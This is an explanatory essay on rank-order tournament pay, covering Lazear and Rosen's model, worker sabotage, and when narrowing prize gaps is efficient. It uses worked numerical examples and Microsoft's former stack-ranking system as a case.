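# Sabotage and pay compression in rank-order tournaments, and what they imply for sharing the gains from AI

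## What a rank-order tournament is and what counts as sabotage

A rank-order tournament is a contest in which pay depends on who did better, not on how much each contestant produced. In tennis, for example, the organisers fix the winner's and loser's prize money before play starts, and the loser gets the same sum whether the match was close or not. Around 1980 economists began to model pay inside firms this way, with colleagues competing for a bonus or a promotion, and they have since applied the same models to lobbying, elections, patent races and war. In all of these, a contestant can get ahead by doing better or by making a rival do worse. Economists call the second method sabotage, using the word far more loosely than people do in everyday speech.

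Microsoft ranked its employees against one another in this way until November 2013. Auerbach (2013), who worked there as a developer and then a development lead between 1998 and 2003, described the procedure in *Tales of an Ex–Microsoft Manager*. Once or twice a year, seven or eight managers met with an index card for each programmer who reported to them. They sorted the cards into four groups, from excellent to awful, then compared people in pairs within each group until they had a single order. Their boss settled arguments and took the order to a similar meeting one level up, where it became part of a larger ranking. Vice-presidents bargained over how many bonuses and raises their organisations would get and handed them out by rank. Most people received a grade of 4.0, 3.5 or 3.0, and a 2.5 more or less meant dismissal. Even in a group of three strong programmers, one would very likely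 be rated above average, one average and one below.

Auerbach complained that one person could rise only as far as others fell, and that this encouraged people to backstab their colleagues. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics literature, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) quote a Microsoft engineer who said that "people responsible for features will openly sabotage other people's efforts". They report that much of the sabotage was subtle, with employees withholding information to keep colleagues from getting ahead in the rankings. Their account relies on press coverage, and they attribute the system to Steve Ballmer, who ran the company from 2000, whereas Auerbach says it existed before then.

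It is hard to say how common such behaviour was. Former employees with a grievance are reliable on how the ranking worked but less so on how often people acted on the motive it gave them. Not all insiders agreed with them. *I have a different view on stack ranking* (2013), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way by someone who had been at Microsoft from 1988, mocked the idea that everybody there hated the system. In Fortune's *A CEO's passionate defense of stack ranking employees* (2013), David Calhoun, then head of the ratings company Nielsen, called himself "a big fan" of relative ranking, and he kept using it.

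Microsoft's stated reason for stopping is more telling, because the company had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem. Miller (2013) reported in *'Stack Ranking' Ends at Microsoft, Generating Heated Debate* that the old rules required managers to mark a small percentage of their staff as underperformers. Lisa Brummel, the head of human resources, said in GeekWire's *Microsoft axes stack ranking* that this forced distribution "wasn't getting at the teamwork principles" the company wanted. The new reviews counted what an employee had contributed to other people's success. Other employers have moved the opposite way. Heckman (2026) reports in *A rushed and complicated system* that a mandate to limit top ratings for US federal employees risks pitting teammates against each other.

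### Why a firm would pay by rank

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, by Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen (1981), gives the standard explanation for why firms pay by rank. A firm that could observe effort reliably and at low cost would pay for effort. Where it can't, it can pay for output, which is easy for some jobs. Salesmen, for example, typically earn by the piece because their sales can be counted. Nobody can count a vice-president's output, but it is often still possible to tell which of two vice-presidents is doing better, because ranking them takes less information than measuring what each produces. If rank costs less to observe than output, the firm can save money by paying by rank.

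Lazear and Rosen used this to explain an oddity in executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple overnight when he becomes president, though his skills have plainly not tripled. The raise makes sense if the president's salary is a prize, which is large because it makes everyone who might one day win it work harder, including the current president earlier in his career.

Paying by rank also protects workers from bad luck that hits all of them at once, such as a market collapse or a supervisor who marks everybody harshly. Under a piece rate (a fixed payment per unit of measured output), every worker's income falls. In a comparison between two workers the shared shock cancels, but each worker now bears the rival's luck as well as his own. If individual luck has a variance of 100 and the common shock a variance of 300, each worker's measured output has a variance of 400, while the difference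 between two workers has a variance of 200. If the common shock's variance is 50, the figures are 150 and 200, and the piece rate is steadier. The argument therefore works only for workers who dislike risk and whose fortunes rise and fall together.

### The contest without sabotage

Lazear and Rosen's basic contest has two workers, j and k, with the same abilities and the same costs. Each worker's output is

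q = μ + ε,

where μ is productive effort, the part the worker controls, and ε is noise, meaning luck and errors of measurement. (In their paper μ is strictly the skill a worker acquires over a career, but the mathematics is the same for effort.) Effort costs the worker C(μ), and each further unit costs more than the last. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂. The difference, W₁ − W₂, is the prize gap.

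Worker j wins if his lead in effort exceeds whatever advantage in luck k happens to have. Write P for the probability of that. His expected payoff is then

W₂ + P × (W₁ − W₂) − C(μ).

He gets W₂ whatever happens, so only the gap is at stake. A little more effort raises P, and he goes on adding effort until the gain in expected prize money no longer covers the cost. Worker k faces the same problem and reaches the same answer, so in equilibrium the two work equally hard, and the condition becomes

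(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(μ).

The right-hand side is the marginal cost of effort, the cost of one more unit. g(0) is how much a little more effort raises a worker's chance of winning when the two contestants are level. Formally, it is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. When luck varies little, near-ties in luck are common and a little more effort often decides the outcome, so g(0) is large; it shrinks as luck varies more. At Microsoft, luck would have included how well a worker's manager argued in the ranking meeting (some were "better fighters than others", in Auerbach's words).

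Three things follow from the condition. Raising both prizes by the same amount doesn't change effort, although it may persuade more people to enter. Narrowing the gap between the prizes reduces effort, whether the firm cuts the winner's pay or raises the loser's. Noise weakens the incentive, so a firm in a business where luck matters more needs a wider gap to get the same effort, as Lazear and Rosen (1979) explain in the working-paper version of *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*.

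Suppose a unit of output sells for $1,000, each worker's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the marginal cost of effort is $40 times the effort already put in. Then g(0) equals 1 ÷ (2σ√π), where σ is the standard deviation, or about 0.028. One more unit of effort therefore raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points.

Effort is efficient when one more unit costs the worker as much as the value it produces. With these figures, that happens at 25 units, where both equal $1,000. The prize gap needed to produce that effort is $1,000 ÷ 0.0282, or about $35,400. Competition among firms for workers pushes average pay up to the average value of output, $25,000, so the winner gets about $42,700 and the loser about $7,300. Each worker's effort costs him $12,500, which leaves him $12,500 on average, the same amount as under an efficient piece rate.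 Lazear and Rosen's main result is that for risk-neutral workers, who care only about average income, the right prize gap produces the same efficient effort as paying each worker the full value of his output.

A wider prize gap would make the workers work harder but leave them worse off on average. With a gap of $40,000, each worker puts in about 28 units of effort, the last few of which cost more than they are worth, and the average net payoff falls to about $12,300. A competing firm could hire these workers away by offering a narrower gap. So there is a limit to how wide the gap should be, even when workers can't sabotage each other.

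The contest also needs a fair amount of luck to work. If the standard deviation is cut to 5 units, the formula gives a gap of only about $17,700, and the loser gets about $16,100. A worker who does nothing then collects nearly all of that $16,100 for certain, while one who works averages $12,500, so the equilibrium no longer holds. Lazear and Rosen prove in general that the effort condition describes a stable outcome only if chance is important enough.

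The efficiency result depends on some strong assumptions. If workers are risk-averse, neither scheme induces the ideal amount of effort, and which scheme they prefer depends on their wealth, their taste for risk and the size of the noise. If workers differ in ability, a mixed contest generally makes one type work too much and the other too little. These workers also don't sort themselves into separate contests, because in the model everyone would rather compete among the best, where the prizes are larger. Auerbach saw the reverse at Microsoft, where people had reason to avoid strong teams because they might end up ranked at the bottom. This is compatible with the model if Microsoft's strong teams offered much the same spread of rewards as its weak ones, so that joining a strong team worsened a person's odds without improving the prizes.

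The assumption that matters most here is that Lazear and Rosen's contestants choose their effort early, without communicating and without knowing who their opponent will be. A worker therefore has nobody in particular to sabotage, and the model gives him no means of doing it. Colleagues who work near each other know who their rivals are and have ways to sabotage them.

### What counts as sabotage

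Lazear returned to the subject in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), where he let workers harm one another as well as exert effort. He defined sabotage as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of ..." (quoted in Chowdhury and Gürtler).

Sabotage covers a wide range of acts, including wrecking a colleague's machine, marking him down unfairly in a peer review, and leaving him out of a meeting he needed to attend. Withholding help is harder to classify, since it would seem to involve no effort or risk. Chowdhury and Gürtler treat sabotage as the opposite of help, which puts both on one scale. In practice, a worker who withholds help often has to conceal what he knows, and he loses goodwill and risks punishment if somebody finds out. As an example from outside the workplace, they cite John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company, who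 in the 1890s employed salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. Sabotage doesn't have to be illegal or even dishonest. They also count advertisements in which the soup maker Progresso pointed out how many of Campbell's soups contained monosodium glutamate.

Lazear's wording leaves out motive, so taken literally it would cover a worker who knowingly slows a colleague down by taking the better equipment for his own job. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that the saboteur means to do damage and expects to gain from it. Their narrower sense is the useful one here, so sabotage means an action that involves some sacrifice and lowers a rival's output in order to improve one's own rank. Motive matters because we can expect a change in the prize gap to affect only the harm that people do to win the prize. Three kinds of behaviour look like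 sabotage but should be kept separate from it.

Cheating that only inflates one's own result is not sabotage. A runner who takes a banned drug improves his rank unfairly, but his rivals run as fast as they would have anyway. Cheating can also impair a rival. Some people claim that the boxer Sonny Liston, in a title fight against Cassius Clay (later Muhammad Ali), wore gloves coated with a banned substance that irritated Clay's eyes. If so, he broke the rules and impaired his opponent in a single act, which Chowdhury and Gürtler reasonably call both cheating and sabotage.

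Punishment also harms its target, but the person who punishes is usually responding to a broken norm or to unfairness, often without seeking material gain. Powerful contestants, however, can write the norms and so present sabotage as punishment. Burma's military junta held the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party won 59 percent of the vote in the 1990 election, under house arrest and called it a punishment. Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude, convincingly, that the detention was sabotage of a political rival.

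Spite is harm that people do for its own sake. In laboratory "money-burning" games, some participants destroy other people's earnings though they gain nothing by it. If an employee hides a file from a colleague he dislikes while both are competing for the same bonus, you can't tell from the act alone whether he did it out of spite or to win. It would help to see whether he still hides files once the bonus is gone, or hides more when it grows. If changing the bonus doesn't change his behaviour, narrowing the prize gap won't stop it.

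Chowdhury and Gürtler name Ronald Dye and, five years later, Lazear as the first economists to allow for destructive behaviour in contests. Dye's three-page paper, *The Trouble with Tournaments* (1984), argues against the tournament as an incentive scheme. Its abstract lists difficulties with handicapping workers of different ability, with other pay schemes that upset the tournament, and with picking a winner when output has several dimensions. It also lists collusion, in which the contestants agree to take it easy and still split the prizes, on average, as before. Collusion is a kind of cooperation that an employer does not want. It wants its staff to share information and help each other with the work, but to keep competing.

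The winner of a two-person contest depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so lowering the rival's output by one unit helps a worker's rank as much as raising his own by one unit. Lazear and Rosen showed how large the gap between prizes should be when workers can only raise their own output. When workers can also lower a rival's output, the prizes that encourage effort may also discourage cooperation.

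## How a larger prize gap produces more sabotage

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear argued that when people compete for a prize, a narrower pay gap gives them less to gain from being uncooperative. Personnel managers often defend narrow pay differences for a different reason, saying that they keep the peace among workers. Lazear doubted this, because good workers may resent a scheme that pays them little more than bad ones.

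### Two ways to raise the odds of winning

The model adds one term to the contest of Lazear and Rosen. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, restate it compactly. A worker's output is

q = μ − θᵣ + ε,

where μ is his own effort, ε is his luck, and θᵣ is the sabotage his rival commits against him, measured in units of output destroyed. (The subscript r marks whatever belongs to the rival.) The rival's output is μᵣ − θ + εᵣ, so the worker's own sabotage, θ, appears only there. He wins if his output is higher than his rival's, which after rearranging means

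(μ + θ) − (μᵣ + θᵣ) > εᵣ − ε.

The left-hand side is the worker's lead, and the right-hand side is the rival's advantage in luck. Effort and sabotage enter the lead in the same way, as a simple sum. Write G for the probability that the rival's luck falls short of a given lead, and Δ for the prize gap, W₁ − W₂. The worker then chooses μ and θ to maximise

W₂ + Δ × G(lead) − C(μ, θ),

where C is the combined cost of both activities. Two identical workers again end up level, so the earlier condition for effort still holds, and sabotage now has one of its own:

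Δ × g(0) = marginal cost of effort,
Δ × g(0) = marginal cost of sabotage.

As before, g(0) is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning when the contestants are level. The left-hand sides are the same because a unit of either activity adds the same amount to the lead, and the prize is worth the same however the worker wins it.

Effort and sabotage differ only in their costs, which determine how much of each the worker chooses. If the marginal cost of each rises as he does more of it, a wider prize gap makes him do more of both until their marginal costs match the higher marginal benefit. A narrower gap reduces both, so Chowdhury and Gürtler stress that compression also leaves whoever runs the contest with less productive effort.

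### An example with numbers

The figures here are an illustration, picked to keep the arithmetic easy. Effort costs μ²/2 and sabotage costs kθ²/2, so a larger k means dearer sabotage. The difference in luck is uniform between −1 and 1, which makes g equal to 0.5: a lead of a tenth of a unit raises the chance of winning by five percentage points. The marginal costs are μ and kθ, and the two conditions become

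μ = gΔ and θ = gΔ/k.

With k = 4 and a prize gap of 2, each worker puts in 1 unit of effort and 0.25 units of sabotage. Each produces 1 unit of output and loses 0.25 to the other's sabotage, so average output is 0.75. Other gaps give the following results.

| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Output per worker | Cost to each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
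| 3 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.41 |

Sabotage grows in step with the gap, but so does effort, and output keeps rising. Sabotage alone therefore doesn't show that a gap is too wide. But the burden on workers rises much faster than output, and a firm has to compensate them for it if it wants to keep them, so there is a best size for the gap.

Output rises with the gap here only because sabotage is harder than productive effort. If k is below 1, each worker destroys more than he produces, and a wider gap lowers output further. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi assume that sabotage is easier than effort for their aggressive workers and get negative output, which they attribute to the simple form of the production function. Real workers can't usually destroy more than their colleagues have produced, so the linear version of the model is best suited to cases where sabotage is modest.

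### Why neither worker can stop alone

At a gap of 2, each worker's effort and sabotage add up to 1.25, so neither has a lead and each wins half the time. Without sabotage, both totals would be 1 and each worker would still win half the time. The sabotage therefore leaves the odds of winning unchanged, but it lowers each worker's output by 0.25, and each spends 0.125 on sabotaging the other.

Both workers would be better off if they both stopped sabotaging each other. The next table shows a worker's expected payoff on top of the loser's pay, with both workers' effort held at 1.

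| | Rival commits no sabotage | Rival commits 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker commits no sabotage | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Worker commits 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Suppose a worker stops sabotaging while his rival continues. He saves 0.125 in costs, but his chance of winning drops from 50 to 37.5 percent, which reduces his expected prize by 0.25 when the prize gap is 2. Making up the difference through honest work would leave him even worse off, since returning to even odds would take 1.25 units of effort and reduce his payoff to about 0.22. If only the rival stops, the worker still does better by continuing, because he then wins 62.5 percent of the time. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each worker gains by sabotaging whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

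A truce would help the workers if they could enforce it, but each would need to know whether the other was keeping to it. Sabotage is usually hidden, and Chowdhury and Gürtler note that hardly anyone outside sport keeps records of it.

A truce also poses a problem for the employer, because effort cancels out of the odds of winning just as sabotage does. If both workers gave up sabotage and also stopped working, each would still win half the time and come out 1 unit above the loser's pay instead of 0.375. Two colleagues who trust each other enough to stop the sabotage may also trust each other enough to slack off, which is the collusion Dye warned about.

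So neither effort nor sabotage helps a worker win when everyone does it, but effort produces something the employer wants, while sabotage destroys it. In contests where effort produces nothing of value, sabotage can do some good. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of an employee who seeks promotion by pestering the boss. His rivals' sabotage is useful if it makes him stop.

### More luck, or dearer sabotage

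Suppose luck matters twice as much, so that the difference in luck ranges from −2 to 2. Then g falls to 0.25. At a gap of 2, effort drops to 0.5 and sabotage to 0.125, exactly as if the firm had halved the gap. More luck weakens the incentives for effort and sabotage in the same proportion, so the ratio of sabotage to effort doesn't change. If the firm doubles the gap to restore effort, sabotage will also return to its earlier level.

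By the same logic, if a firm measures performance more accurately and leaves the prize gap unchanged, sabotage rises along with effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) describes the effect for effort alone. When the contest involves less risk, both players work harder and bear higher effort costs, but neither becomes more likely to win because the increases are equal.

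As in the contest without sabotage, the equilibrium breaks down when luck matters too little, but sabotage raises the amount of luck needed to sustain it. Suppose the prize gap is 2 and the difference in luck ranges only from −0.75 to 0.75. The two conditions then imply costs of about 1.11 per worker. An even chance of winning the gap is worth only 1, so a worker would do better to do nothing and collect the loser's pay. Without sabotage the costs would be 0.89 and the contest would survive. In the original example, where luck ranges from −1 to 1, the equilibrium with sabotage survives only up to a gap of 3.2. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster 2006) lists Lazear's paper among several that face this problem. For one standard distribution of luck, Münster finds that the problem goes away if the variance is high enough.

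Raising the cost of sabotage reduces sabotage without reducing effort, unlike adding noise or narrowing the prize gap. If k rises from 4 to 8, sabotage falls from 0.25 to 0.125 while effort stays at 1, so output rises to 0.875. Chowdhury and Gürtler define the cost of sabotage to include the expected punishment, the trouble of hiding the act and the work of carrying it out, and an employer can influence at least the first two. In the model, raising this cost is plainly the better remedy where it is possible, and pay compression is for sabotage that nobody can detect or punish.

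The illustration also assumes that the first bit of sabotage costs almost nothing, so workers always commit some. Many people would balk at the first act, out of conscience or fear of dismissal. If each unit of sabotage carries an extra cost of 0.5, nobody sabotages at gaps of 1 or less, so widening the gap up to that point raises effort without causing sabotage. At a gap of 2, each worker commits 0.125 units of sabotage.

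Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview*, describes a later model of his own that also has a threshold. The contest has two stages, and sabotage raises the rival's cost of working instead of destroying finished output. Up to the threshold, effort rises with the prize and there is no sabotage. Above it, effort stays flat and further increases in the prize produce only more sabotage. If this model describes a workplace correctly, cutting an oversized prize back to the threshold would eliminate sabotage without reducing effort, whereas in Lazear's model compression always reduces effort somewhat.

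Sabotage is also more attractive in Lazear's two-person contest than it would be in a larger one. A worker who raises his own output improves his position against every rival, while one who damages a single rival gains only against that rival, and the other contestants benefit too. In one of Münster's examples, where effort and sabotage are equally burdensome, each of n contestants commits only 1/(n − 1) as much sabotage as effort. That is half as much with three contestants and a tenth as much with eleven. Effort and sabotage both still rise in proportion to the prize. Amegashie reports that in some models sabotage disappears once there are enough contestants.

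### When work and sabotage compete for the same hours

So far the cost of sabotage has been separate from the cost of effort. But a worker who spends time undermining a colleague has less time for his own job. Amegashie considers the extreme case, in which cost depends only on the sum of effort and sabotage. The two conditions then become the same equation. It determines the worker's total but not how he divides it between effort and sabotage, because an hour of either adds the same amount to his lead at the same cost.

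With the earlier gap of 2 and a cost of half the square of total work and sabotage, each worker's total is 1. If it all goes into work, each worker's output is 1. If both workers put a quarter into sabotage, each one's effort is 0.75 and the rival destroys 0.25, which leaves 0.5. Each hour diverted to sabotage reduces output twice, through the work left undone and the work destroyed. A wider gap raises the total, but this version of the model doesn't determine whether sabotage rises with it.

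That indeterminacy is fragile. If we return to the original costs and add a moderate term, say μθ/2, for the difficulty of fitting both activities into one day, effort is about 0.93 and sabotage about 0.13, and both again grow in proportion to the gap. Sabotage is lower than before because it now interferes with work, which is the easier way to win.

Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, poses a more serious challenge to Lazear's result. Chen also assumes that cost depends only on the total of effort and sabotage. In his production function, which Münster sets out, each unit of effort adds the same amount to output, but each further unit of sabotage destroys less than the one before. The first rumour about a colleague, for example, hurts him more than the tenth.

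For two identical workers the result follows in a few lines. Let θ now stand for time spent on sabotage, ψ(θ) for the output it destroys, and suppose that a unit of time spent working produces one unit of output. The conditions are

Δ × g(0) × 1 = marginal cost of time,
Δ × g(0) × ψ′(θ) = marginal cost of time.

Here ψ′(θ) is the output destroyed by one more unit of time spent on sabotage. Since the right-hand sides are equal, ψ′(θ) must equal 1, regardless of the prize gap. The worker sabotages until another hour of it would improve his relative output no more than an hour of work would, and then switches to work. A larger prize gap makes him work longer hours, but he spends no more of them on sabotage.

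For example, suppose that time θ spent on sabotage destroys √(0.4θ) units of output, g is 0.5, and each worker's cost is half the square of their total time. Each worker then spends 0.1 on sabotage and destroys 0.2 units, whether the gap is 1, 2 or 3. Effort rises from 0.4 to 0.9 to 1.4 across those gaps. Narrowing the gap from 2 to 1 would reduce output by 0.5 units per worker without preventing any sabotage. Sabotage would begin to shrink only at gaps below 0.2, where nobody does any productive work.

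Chowdhury and Gürtler say this outcome requires "very restrictive assumptions" about production and costs, and Amegashie attributes it to a linearity assumption. The derivation does depend on every hour of work producing the same amount. If people tire, or do the most valuable tasks first, a worker already putting in long hours for a large prize gains little from another hour of work. Sabotage then becomes the better use of that hour, and sabotage again rises with the prize gap.

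The neutral case still deserves attention. If returns to work diminish only slowly and sabotage mainly takes time away from work, the prize gap will have only a weak effect on sabotage, and compression will mostly reduce effort. Those conditions could describe a campaign against a colleague that takes up whole afternoons. They fit much less well with withholding information a colleague needs, the kind of sabotage reported from Microsoft. Withholding information takes almost no time away from work, so its cost is nearly separate from the cost of effort, as in the worked example, and Lazear's prediction that sabotage grows with the prize gap is more likely to hold.

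## How far a firm should narrow the gap

Lazear's main result is that "within the relevant groups, some wage compression is efficient". A firm does best with a smaller pay gap between the people it ranks against each other than it would choose if nobody could commit sabotage. Stewart (1995) explains in *Adverse Selection and Pay Equality* that a firm could end sabotage by paying everyone a salary that ignores performance, but that would also end the legitimate work the prize encourages. So the firm keeps the prize but makes it smaller.

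Because this benchmark is hypothetical, we can't tell from a payroll alone whether a firm has compressed its pay. Lazear and Shaw (2007) report in *Personnel Economics* that the worker at the 90th percentile earned about 1.9 times the median hourly wage in 1974 and about 2.3 times three decades later, and that pay gaps also widened within firms. Firms may have widened their gaps for other reasons and still kept them narrower than they would have without the threat of sabotage.

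### The best gap in the two-worker example

In the earlier example, effort costs μ²/2, sabotage costs kθ²/2, and g, the effect of a small lead on the chance of winning, is 0.5. Write x for gΔ, which here is half the prize gap. Each worker then supplies x units of effort and x/k units of sabotage. The surplus per worker, meaning output minus the cost of effort and sabotage, is

x(1 − 1/k) − x²(1 + 1/k)/2.

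The first term is the output that survives sabotage, and the second is the burden on the worker. The surplus is highest at

x = (k − 1)/(k + 1),

compared with x = 1 when sabotage is impossible. With k = 4, the best x is 0.6, so the best gap falls from 2 to 1.2. The surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.225, which is still less than half of the 0.5 that the same workers would produce if they couldn't sabotage each other.

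A firm gains by narrowing the gap from 2, even though this discourages effort. At a gap of 2, the last bit of effort costs the worker almost exactly what it produces, so losing it hardly matters, whereas the last bit of sabotage is a pure loss. If the firm cuts the gap from 2 to 1.8, the value of effort net of its cost falls only from 0.5 to 0.495, while the total cost of sabotage (the output destroyed plus the trouble of destroying it) falls from 0.375 to 0.326. Each further cut loses more on effort and saves less on sabotage. Going from 1.2 to 1 would lose 0.045 on effort and save only 0.039 on sabotage.

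This reasoning doesn't depend on the numbers used. Some compression is efficient whenever a slightly narrower gap would reduce sabotage at all. The reasoning fails in Chen's special case, where the gap doesn't affect sabotage, and in firms where nobody would commit sabotage at the ordinary gap.

How much compression is best depends on how costly sabotage is.

| Cost of sabotage (k) | Best x | Best gap | Surplus at a gap of 2 | Surplus at the best gap |
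|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.250 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| Sabotage impossible | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When k = 1, sabotage is exactly as hard on a worker as effort, so each worker does equal amounts of both and destroys as much as his rival makes. Output is therefore zero at every gap, and a wider gap only tires the workers more. The best gap is zero, which means no tournament. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Robert Drago and Geoffrey Turnbull reached the same conclusion in 1991 for firms where sabotage is a serious threat, and that they suggested such firms motivate their workers another way.

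In the row for k = 2, a gap of 2 leaves everyone worse off than no contest would, but a gap of 0.67 is still worth having, so a firm that dropped the contest without trying a smaller gap would be giving up too early. At k = 9, compression adds only about 0.02 to the surplus, and a firm could reasonably leave the gap as it is.

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi also find that the gap should shrink in a contest among aggressive workers, but they keep it above zero. That is hard to reconcile with their model, where negative output makes the best gap zero.

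The percentage cut carries over to other cases better than the gap itself. If luck matters twice as much, the best gap for k = 4 doubles to 2.4, but the best gap without sabotage also doubles, to 4, so the firm should still cut it by 40 percent. The firm doesn't have to be very precise, either. With the original amount of luck, any gap between 1 and 1.4 gives at least 97 percent of the highest surplus.

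### Who gains from compression

So far all output has come from effort above the minimum, which leaves too little to pay the loser a positive wage. Suppose instead that each worker also produces 1 unit by doing the basic job. Suppose too, as Tachibanaki and Takeuchi do, that firms compete for workers until all output goes into pay.

At a gap of 2, average output is 1.75, so the winner gets 2.75 and the loser 0.75. At a gap of 1.2, average output is 1.45, so the winner gets 2.05 and the loser 0.85. Average pay is 0.3 lower at the smaller gap, but the cost of effort and sabotage per worker is 0.4 lower, at 0.225 instead of 0.625. Workers are therefore better off on average, with pay minus this cost rising from 1.125 to 1.225.

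The firm makes no profit in either case. It narrows the gap because a competitor could otherwise do so and hire its workers away. If the firm had little competition, and workers would stay for anything worth at least 1 to them, it could keep the gain and raise its profit per worker from 0.125 to 0.225. It would still choose a gap of 1.2 but lower both prizes by the same amount, which doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

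These workers prefer the narrower gap because, before the contest, each has an even chance of losing and would rather work somewhere with less sabotage. Fairness, which they don't care about, is a separate explanation for compressed pay.

### Why compression is a blunt tool

With these costs, compression reduces effort and sabotage in the same proportion. When k = 4, sabotage is a quarter of effort whatever the gap. Cutting the gap from 2 to 1.2 lowers both by 40 percent, so rivals still destroy a quarter of what each worker's effort produces.

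Doubling the cost of sabotage to k = 8 raises the surplus at a gap of 2 to about 0.31, more than any amount of compression achieves at k = 4. It also widens the best gap from 1.2 to about 1.56. A firm that gets better at catching saboteurs can therefore use a wider pay gap.

Effort and sabotage fall in the same proportion only because the marginal cost of each rises in a straight line. Other cost curves are just as plausible. Suppose each worker still commits 0.25 units of sabotage at a gap of 2, but sabotage varies with either the square root or the square of the gap. The square root suits a workplace where small acts are easy to hide but the risk then climbs steeply, so people commit about as much as they can hide. The square suits one where the first acts are hard and further ones come more easily.

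| Sabotage varies with | Best gap | Effort | Sabotage | Surplus at a gap of 2 | Surplus at the best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the gap | 1.49 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.167 | 0.198 |
| The gap itself | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| Square of the gap | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.083 | 0.296 |

In the square-root case, compression cuts effort by a quarter and sabotage by only 14 percent, so it helps only slightly. In the square case, it cuts effort by 44 percent and sabotage by 68 percent, and the surplus more than triples. All three cases start from the same amount of sabotage, so to decide how far to compress pay, a firm needs to know both how much sabotage it has and how fast sabotage falls relative to effort as the gap narrows.

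### When sabotage is a single act

Some sabotage, like a false complaint about a colleague, is all or nothing. Most of its cost to the saboteur, such as the risk of dismissal, is the same however much he stands to win. Suppose the only available act destroys 0.25 units of the rival's output and has a fixed cost of 0.2. It raises the saboteur's chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the pay gap is more than 1.6.

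At a gap of 2, both workers commit sabotage, and the surplus is only 0.05. If the firm cuts the gap to 1.7, both still commit sabotage and both work less, so the surplus falls to 0.04. At 1.6, neither gains from sabotage, and the surplus rises to 0.48, close to the 0.5 available when sabotage is impossible. Narrowing the gap further only reduces effort; at 1.2, for example, the surplus is 0.42.

A firm that tries a small cut and sees no improvement might therefore wrongly conclude that compression doesn't work. If the firm doesn't know the threshold, it should lean towards the narrower gap in this case, because narrowing the gap to 1.4 still yields a surplus of about 0.46, while stopping at 1.7 loses nearly all the surplus.

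In practice the threshold is probably less sharp, because people differ in how much they fear being caught and how guilty they would feel. If the cost of the act is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3 across a workforce, three-quarters of workers commit it at a gap of 2, half at 1.6, a quarter at 1.2 and none at 0.8, so each of these cuts removes some sabotage. If the act costs everyone at least 0.25, nobody commits it even at a gap of 2, and the firm has no reason to narrow the gap.

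### Whether able workers would resent it or leave

One objection to compression is that it takes money from the people who deserve it most. Lazear accepted that they might resent it, but his case for compression doesn't rest on morale. His argument also applies only to people who compete with each other. A firm can pay its lawyers far more than its receptionists without giving anyone a reason for sabotage, because no receptionist is competing to become a lawyer. But a large gap between a vice-president's pay and the president's can give vice-presidents a reason to sabotage each other, because they compete for the higher salary.

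Within a single contest, the objection is partly right. Suppose one of the two workers finds effort easier and puts in 30 percent more than his colleague at any gap. As before, k = 4, base output is 1 and total pay equals total output. At a gap of 2, the able worker wins 65 percent of the time and gets about 1.43 after costs, while his colleague gets about 0.98. At a gap of 1.2, he wins 59 percent of the time and gets about 1.37, while his colleague gets about 1.21. Narrowing the gap therefore leaves the able worker about 0.06 worse off and his colleague about 0.23 better off.

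If the firm knows which worker is the able one, it can make up his loss by moving 0.1 of pay from his colleague to him, whoever wins. Each worker's gain from winning stays the same, so neither changes his behaviour, and both end up better off than they were at a gap of 2. A firm can therefore reward ability without encouraging sabotage by putting the reward into base pay.

Often, though, the firm can't tell who is able when it hires. Stewart analyses this case in a model without sabotage, where workers dislike risk and the able ones find effort less burdensome. Able workers benefit from having weaker colleagues, who are easier to beat, so firms design the contest to suit the less able and keep them in it. The resulting prize gap is narrower than either group would have in a contest of its own. In many other markets with hidden quality, firms instead design contracts to suit the best workers,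 who would otherwise leave because they are subsidising the rest.

A rival firm could try to attract only the able workers by offering a larger prize. Those workers would then compete against each other, so the offer would have to be generous to draw them. In Stewart's mixed equilibrium, any offer that generous also attracts less able workers, whom the firm couldn't hire profitably. He couldn't establish in general when this equilibrium exists, but his numerical examples suggest that it does when able workers are few and find effort easy. The model gives a reason why able workers might stay in a firm with compressed pay, though both groups would prefer wider gaps if firms could tell them apart.

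The risk of losing people also depends on how easily other employers can identify the best ones. Lazear and Shaw give the example of a hedge fund that pays every trader the same average wage. Its best traders will leave, because another fund can easily measure how much each one makes and pay them accordingly. Commercial banks pay for hours at the desk instead, because loans take years to mature. Firms use tournaments mainly where individual output is hard to measure, so rival employers would also struggle to identify their best people. The risk is greater where many firms can use the same skills. Lazear and Shaw say that programmers' skills in Silicon Valley were once often specific to one company, and that mobility rose as more firms could use them.

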